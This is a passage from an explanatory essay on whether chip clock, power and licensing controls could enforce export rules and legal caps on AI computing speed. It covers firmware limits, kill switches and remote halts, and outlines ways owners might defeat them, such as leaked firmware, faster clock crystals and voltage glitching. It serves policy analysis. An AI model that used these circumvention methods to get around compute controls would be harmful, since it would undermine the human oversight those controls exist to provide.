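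- If firmware or the driver holds the card to a fixed number of AI operations per second, a higher clock would make no difference until someone defeated the limiter.

The first design would give NVIDIA a good reason to impose the clock and power limit locks that the forum user described. Measuring matrix multiplication at two clock speeds would settle the question.

### Rated speed and reachable speed

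An overclocked RTX 4090D can exceed a TPP of 4,800, but that alone does not make its export illegal. Legality depends on two sentences in the 2023 rule that differ somewhat. One requires exporters to calculate the multiply-add rate at its "maximum value theoretically possible". Under the next, the rate is assumed to be the highest the manufacturer claims in its published material.

Read alone, the first sentence might cover any clock that the chip could reach. An RTX 4090D would then exceed the threshold, since reviewers ran one at 3,045 MHz. The second sentence gives a more practical test, because an official can look up a boost clock more easily than find out how far every chip will overclock. NVIDIA's ban on factory overclocks fits the second reading, and its choice of scores just below the threshold would make little sense if overclocking counted.

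The 2023 definition of TPP contains no equivalent of "programmable", so it is unclear which speed counts for a chip with adjustable speed. A maker might argue that a chip with a firmware limit should have the lower score in its data sheet, even if a buyer could remove the limit. An official might answer that the theoretical maximum is the speed without the limit.

A setting that the buyer controls would be especially hard to defend. Locking an H200's clock at 780 MHz would cut its effective TPP to about 6,750, and locking it at 550 MHz would cut it to just under 4,800. But NVIDIA advertises the chip at its full speed, and a single command removes the lock, so the H200's legal TPP would remain about 15,830 on either reading.

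For gaming cards above the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security at first relied on documents. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) lists what an exporter had to submit before using the licence exception. The list includes the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet showing how the maker designed and marketed it, but no test results.

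### Laboratory tests before export

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced testing in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on more powerful chips. Until then, it had presumed it would refuse licences to export chips like the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

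The applicant has to state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, rate of data transfer to other chips and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. It also has to explain any change in the specifications since the product's launch. An independent laboratory must then review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The main conditions are:

- The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there.
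- It must have no financial interest in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, apart from its testing fee.
- It must confirm that the TPP and the other performance figures, apart from power consumption, are at or below those in the application.
- It may test a representative sample, but it has to choose the sample itself.

Sampling works well for checking that a shipment contains the right model, since all the chips should have the same specifications. It is less reliable for finding a few altered chips. If 1% of the chips in a large shipment ran faster than stated, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 37% of the time.

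TPP is also hard to measure because it is a theoretical peak that real programs do not reach. Kim, Lee and colleagues got less than 60% of an H100's 8-bit peak. A laboratory could therefore measure a speed well below a chip's stated TPP even if the chip's true peak were above it. To confirm the peak, the laboratory would also have to establish how many arithmetic units are active, how much each does per cycle and how fast the clock can run.

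The rule does not specify a test method. It does not state whether the laboratory should test a chip with its factory settings or first try to remove any limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (2026) announcement describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the rule names only performance figures and does not mention attempts to change the firmware or raise the clock.

That choice could decide the result for an RTX 4090D, because an extra 50 MHz takes the card past a TPP of 4,800. It matters much less for the H200, which has a TPP of about 17,100 at its maximum clock of 1,980 MHz. The H200 would need about 2,430 MHz to reach the 2026 threshold of 21,000, so it stays below that threshold without any special limit on its speed.

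## Could these controls enforce a legal limit on AI computing speed?

The US export thresholds apply to one chip at a time. Some proposals for governing AI would cap the speed of a whole AI system, however many chips it runs on.

### A cap on a whole system

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a 2025 essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes two hard limits to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people:

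- The total computation behind any AI output, including the model's training, could not exceed 10^27 operations.
- The compute rate of an AI model's outputs could not exceed 10^20 operations per second.

Both figures are starting points that governments could adjust. The limits would be legally binding, and hardware controls would help enforce them.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the compute rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one model running steadily, Aguirre treats this as roughly the total speed of its chip cluster. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so the limit of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s.

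How many chips it takes to reach a given speed depends on the number format, which Aguirre leaves to a future technical standard. In a note, Aguirre equates a lower threshold of 10^18 operations per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of the newer B200s. The B200 is not ten times as fast as the H100 in the same format, so the B200 figure probably assumes a format with shorter numbers.

Slowing each chip would not enforce the cap by itself, because the speed of the system also depends on how many chips it has:

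peak rate of the system = number of connected chips × peak rate of each chip

At 780 MHz, an H200 peaks at 422 trillion operations per second, and an operator could still reach 10^20 operations per second by connecting about 237,000 of them. A clock limit therefore limits a system's total speed only if something else limits the number of chips.

Aguirre lists a "speed limit" for models among the things that secure hardware could provide. He suggests enforcing it through permitted connections between chips "or by more sophisticated means", but does not propose a clock limit. With permitted connections, each chip would hold a list of the chips it may exchange data with, and could not connect to any others. If the lists limited every cluster to 100,000 H100s, the chips could run at full speed without exceeding the cap.

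Limits on connections also have weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 hardware controls and puts networking limits built into chips in the lowest category, "speculative". Developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet links between continents. Running models together may need even less bandwidth, because AI agents can cooperate by exchanging short texts. Aguirre's definition would treat such a group as one system, because it counts every computation that could have changed an output. However, a chip cannot detect whether a message came from a person or another model.

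A government would therefore also have to know who owns the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead, relies on tracking AI chips and verifying their use. A register of new chips is practical because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, but finding chips that have already left the official market is harder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that more than a million of NVIDIA's deliberately slowed chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

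### What an imposed limit needs

A limit imposed on an unwilling owner has five requirements that a chosen limit does not:

- The authority must control who can sign firmware.
- The machine's administrator must not be able to raise the setting.
- The chip must reject older firmware that lacks the limit.
- The owner must not be able to falsify the measurement on which the limit depends.
- An inspector must be able to confirm that the limit is in force.

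Whoever holds the signing key could approve new firmware that raises any of the power, clock or temperature limits. The chipmaker holds the key, so the law would have to bind the chipmaker. It would also have to cover board makers, whose signed firmware images with very high power limits have already leaked. Petrie (2024) warns in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that an attacker could steal the key or persuade an employee to plant a back door. Other countries may also object to a limit that a foreign company can change.

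Protection against old firmware also works the same way for all three limits. The chip stores the number of the lowest firmware version it may run and blocks anything older. The memory holding that number can only count upwards. According to Petrie, NVIDIA promises this "rollback protection" in its product brief for one version of the H100. However, a chip can keep running a flawed signed version until an update raises the stored number past it, and owners may refuse that update.

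The three limits differ much more on the remaining requirements:

| Requirement | Power limit | Clock limit | Temperature limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting the administrator cannot raise | The maker can lower the maximum in the VBIOS | The maker can remove the higher clocks and block positive offsets | The maker can fix the threshold, but a better cooler weakens its effect |
| A measurement the owner cannot falsify | Weak, because the owner can alter the board's current sensing | Stronger, because the chip can count its own clock cycles | Weak, because the owner can cool the chip or its sensor |
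| Proof of the maximum speed | Poor, because speed at a given wattage varies | Good for peak operations per second in a given format | None |

A clock limit comes closest to meeting all five, though an owner might still tamper with the speed measurement. A GPU produces its core clock by multiplying a slower reference signal, which usually comes from a crystal on the board. If the owner fitted a faster crystal, the chip could run faster than its firmware calculated. Petrie suggests that a chip could detect tampering by comparing several of its internal clocks, but this would help only if those clocks did not all depend on the same crystal.

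For proof, Petrie proposes device attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own state with a private key that the owner cannot read. If the report includes the firmware version and the lowest version the chip will accept, an inspector can look up the highest clock that this firmware allows.

The inspector could also time a large matrix multiplication. An H200 with a 780 MHz limit should never exceed 422 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a faster result would show that the limit had failed. A slower result would prove little without attestation, because the owner could have locked the clock just for the test.

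Even a perfect clock limit would cap a GPU's operations per second rather than the speed at which a model writes. Locking an H200 at 780 MHz often slowed light decode by only about 1%, so an authority that wanted slower answers would also have to limit the memory.

### Licences, meters and throttles

Most proposals for controls inside AI chips concern permission to compute, not speed. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, proposed "offline licensing", under which a chip works fully only while it has an unexpired digital licence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide such a system into three parts:

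1. A licence states how much computation the chip may perform.
2. A meter records how much it has performed.
3. A throttling action slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

Petrie worked out a version that a chipmaker might deliver as a firmware update. The regulator signs a small file that contains a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature and identity number, and rejects any licence number that is not higher than the last one it used. It then counts down the allowance as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

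Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last an H100 about 6.3 days at 1,830 MHz or 14.8 days at 780 MHz. The licence therefore limits total use, not speed. A regulator could limit the average speed by issuing one licence every 14.8 days, but the owner could still run the chip at full speed for 6.3 days and leave it idle for the other 8.5.

Smaller licences would hold the speed closer to the average. An hourly allowance of 2.8 trillion cycles would limit the chip to an average of 780 MHz over each hour. But the chip has to record which licences it has used, and Petrie expects it to have perhaps tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits for this. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last 100 hours. Alternatively, he suggests that the chip could send the regulator a new random number with each request and accept only a reply that contains it. This needs no permanent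 record of past licences, but the owner has to contact the regulator often.

The RAND researchers list energy use as a possible meter, but measuring it would rely on the same sensors that overclockers have altered. Undervolting would also allow more computation within the same energy limit. In the telescope study, an undervolted K20 did 36% more operations per joule than the same card at its factory settings. Counting clock cycles avoids both problems, which supports Petrie's choice of that meter.

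According to Ansari, the RAND scheme would throttle a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its performance. Existing clock settings could not slow a chip that much, because the slowest clock an H200 supports still leaves 19% of its rated peak. The firmware would also have to switch off most of the SMs or pause them most of the time. O'Gara and colleagues point out that researchers still need to study how owners might circumvent throttling on current chips. The experience of overclockers and miners is useful evidence on that question.

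*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a hardened security module on every data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where required, its licence was current. A regulator could then lower a clock limit by having the chipmaker sign new firmware, and if owners refused the update, their chips would stop working.

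Estimates of how soon this could happen vary widely. Petrie thinks a robust firmware version might take six months to develop, partly because, unlike NVIDIA's mining limiter, it would not have to recognise particular programs. CNAS estimates that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to 4 years, and Ansari cites a further 4 years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. Chips already on the market have counters, designed for debugging, that track operations, data transfers and power, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for control against a hostile owner.

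Later designs are meant to make the controls harder to remove. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would disable a piece of essential circuitry if new authorisation did not arrive. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks could also include defences against attackers who measure or disturb their power supply.

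The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a more flexible system, in which certified firmware would check that a chip's work complied with rules agreed by several parties. A maximum clock speed could be one of those rules.

US lawmakers have so far considered less intrusive controls. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export. These mechanisms might include periodic checks of the chips' location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends such checks against the charge that they would create a "kill switch", saying they could not slow a chip or turn it off.

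### Stopping a chip instead of slowing it

The most detailed recent plan for an international agreement relies on halting chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in mid-2026, recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that cryptographic software would eventually let either country halt the chips at any time. Until that software is ready, the plan allows cruder kill switches.

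Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes American chips that need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running, so China could halt them by sending no more. An owner couldn't avoid the halt by blocking the messages, because that would also stop the chips. NVIDIA's power brake is easier to defeat, since an owner can disconnect it and keep running at full speed.

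Plan A supplements its chip controls by moving nearly all American data centres to Mongolia, as part of an arrangement called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". *5 Plan A scenarios* notes that controls inside chips may be hard to protect from someone with physical access, and that destroying a data centre is much easier than detecting distant tampering.

A remote halt is a response to a broken agreement or an emergency. A country might hesitate to use it over a small violation because it would also stop the work that hospitals and scientists do on the same chips. A clock limit applies all the time and lets that work continue, but the chips' owner can keep looking for a way to remove it while the chips earn money.

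Slowed chips are also a form of "dry tinder", meaning computing capacity that builds up during a slowdown and could make AI progress much faster if the slowdown ended suddenly. A data centre full of H200s limited to 780 MHz could do compute-bound work 2.3 times as fast as soon as someone removed the limit. Fuses that permanently disabled some of the SMs would leave no speed to restore, but the authority could not relax the limit later.

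China could combine the two methods by sending its "continue" messages only to chips whose attestation showed the agreed maximum clock. Removing the clock limit would then also stop the chip. This would still depend on the attestation key staying secret and on the chip reporting its clock correctly.

### Would data centres do what hobbyists did?

Overclockers raised the power limits on their own cards for modest gains. A company with 100,000 H100s limited to 780 MHz would gain far more by removing the limit. For compute-bound work, this would add as much throughput as buying another 135,000 limited chips, which would cost $5.4 billion at the $40,000 per H100 that Astral Codex Ten gives.

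The company could also afford attacks that no hobbyist attempted. Ansari notes that commercially available tools can disturb a chip's voltage while it checks a licence, making it accept a false one. Governments have laboratories that can cut and rewire the circuits inside a chip. CNAS warns that commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

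Petrie and Ansari both expect the number of chips to protect the limit, because delicate hardware attacks are hard to repeat thousands of times. This argument is convincing for attacks that rewire the inside of a chip, but less so for attacks that only require soldering on the board. If a technician needed an hour per card, 50 people could alter 100,000 cards in about a year. If 1% of the cards failed, the company would lose $40 million worth of chips, which is less than 1% of what it stood to gain. A limit that an owner could defeat by tampering with the board's current sensors would therefore be a poor choice even for a large data centre.

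Attacks that consist of a file are even easier to repeat. Most of the hobbyists' successes spread as files, including edited VBIOS images, leaked images with high power limits, NVIDIA's mistaken driver and the mining programs that evaded its limiter. An administrator can install a file on 100,000 machines almost as easily as on one. In this respect the hobbyists' experience applies directly to a legal limit, and it suggests that these controls are more likely to fail through a mistake by the chipmaker or a leak from a board maker than through a broken signature.

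Large owners also have more to lose than a hobbyist who risked one card by voiding its warranty, because a data centre depends on its supplier for repairs, updates and the next generation of chips. Petrie suggests making the firmware update a condition of the warranty and of favourable treatment in future purchases. These penalties would have little effect on someone using smuggled chips, who has no warranty and no official supplier.

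Inspection makes the biggest difference. Overclockers published their results, and nobody inspected their cards. A company hiding its alterations would have to keep its staff quiet and leave no marks on any chip that an inspector might choose. Altering only a few chips would be safer but would gain little. If a company removed a 780 MHz limit from 1% of its chips, its total peak throughput would rise by 1.3%, and an inspector who could recognise an altered chip would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 300.

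How much this deters an owner depends on what he fears. O'Gara and colleagues use three categories from CNAS:

| Setting | The owner's attitude | Likely value of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little on attacks and strongly fears discovery | High |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends heavily but still wants to avoid discovery | High if tampering leaves lasting evidence |
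| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and does not care about discovery | Low, unless a violation leads to a halt or other penalty |

Most companies under a domestic law would probably fall into the first category, and a government that secretly broke a treaty would fall into the second. Ansari argues that a treaty should therefore require that tampering leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than that chips be impossible to alter. He thinks governments pose a more serious threat by inserting a back door during design or manufacture than by attacking individual chips, because a back door could affect a whole production run.

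### The cost of slowing every use

Critics of chip controls object that AI chips have many legitimate uses, and that no known technique can identify the dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else's privacy. The evidence supports this objection. According to Ansari, software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when cloud customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their programs. Cryptocurrency miners got around a limiter that only had to recognise one algorithm. Distinguishing a dangerous AI program from a harmless one is much harder, because both can consist of the same matrix multiplications.

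A uniform clock limit avoids this problem because it applies equally to all uses. Enforcing it requires no information about a customer's data, model or purpose, although inspectors would still have to visit data centres and keep track of chips. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's similar rules with the regulation of companies that make and sell addictive medicines, which is a nuisance for the industry but has not created a surveillance state.

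The limit also slows harmless work, and could slow it more than the kind of AI system that prompted the limit. At 780 MHz, a compute-bound scientific simulation would take about 2.3 times as long, while an AI agent that spent most of its time on light decode might hardly slow down.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for a more selective throttle. They simulated an A100 and restricted different parts of its memory system, aiming to slow language models without slowing other programs as much. These were the effects of some of the most severe restrictions:

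| Restriction | Loss of prefill speed | Loss of decode speed |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory clock cut to one-eighth | 60% | 68% |
| On-chip cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |

Making the cache smaller hurts prefill because data can no longer stay there for reuse. A longer cache delay hurts decode because the SMs have too little other work while they wait. In tests on six programs without language models, restricting the cache caused much smaller losses, whereas switching off SMs slowed nearly everything. Ma, Forzani and colleagues conclude that clock cuts are effective but better suited to coarse control.

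Each throttle would need only about 10,000 storage elements or fewer, and the speed would settle within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But the results come from simulations, and chipmakers would have to build the circuits into new chips. The claim that software could not bypass the throttles depends on the assumption that no attacker can alter the chip itself. The throttles can slow language models more than some other programs, but they cannot separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

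Uniform limits would also slow research on making AI safe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares the plan with a "naive" slowdown that uses harsh computing caps and makes no exception for safety research. It argues that a naive slowdown is probably better than none, but that the difference between a naive slowdown and a well-managed one is larger than the difference between a naive slowdown and none. An authority could let approved laboratories run their chips faster, but it would have to decide who qualified and check what they did with the extra speed.

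The burden would grow if the authority had to keep lowering the cap. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved as fast, the cap would have to fall from 10^20 to about 10^18 operations per second within five years to have the same effect. About 1,000 H100s can reach that speed, so the cap would affect many universities and ordinary businesses. Aguirre acknowledges that, at that rate of improvement, a computation limit would not remain useful for very long.
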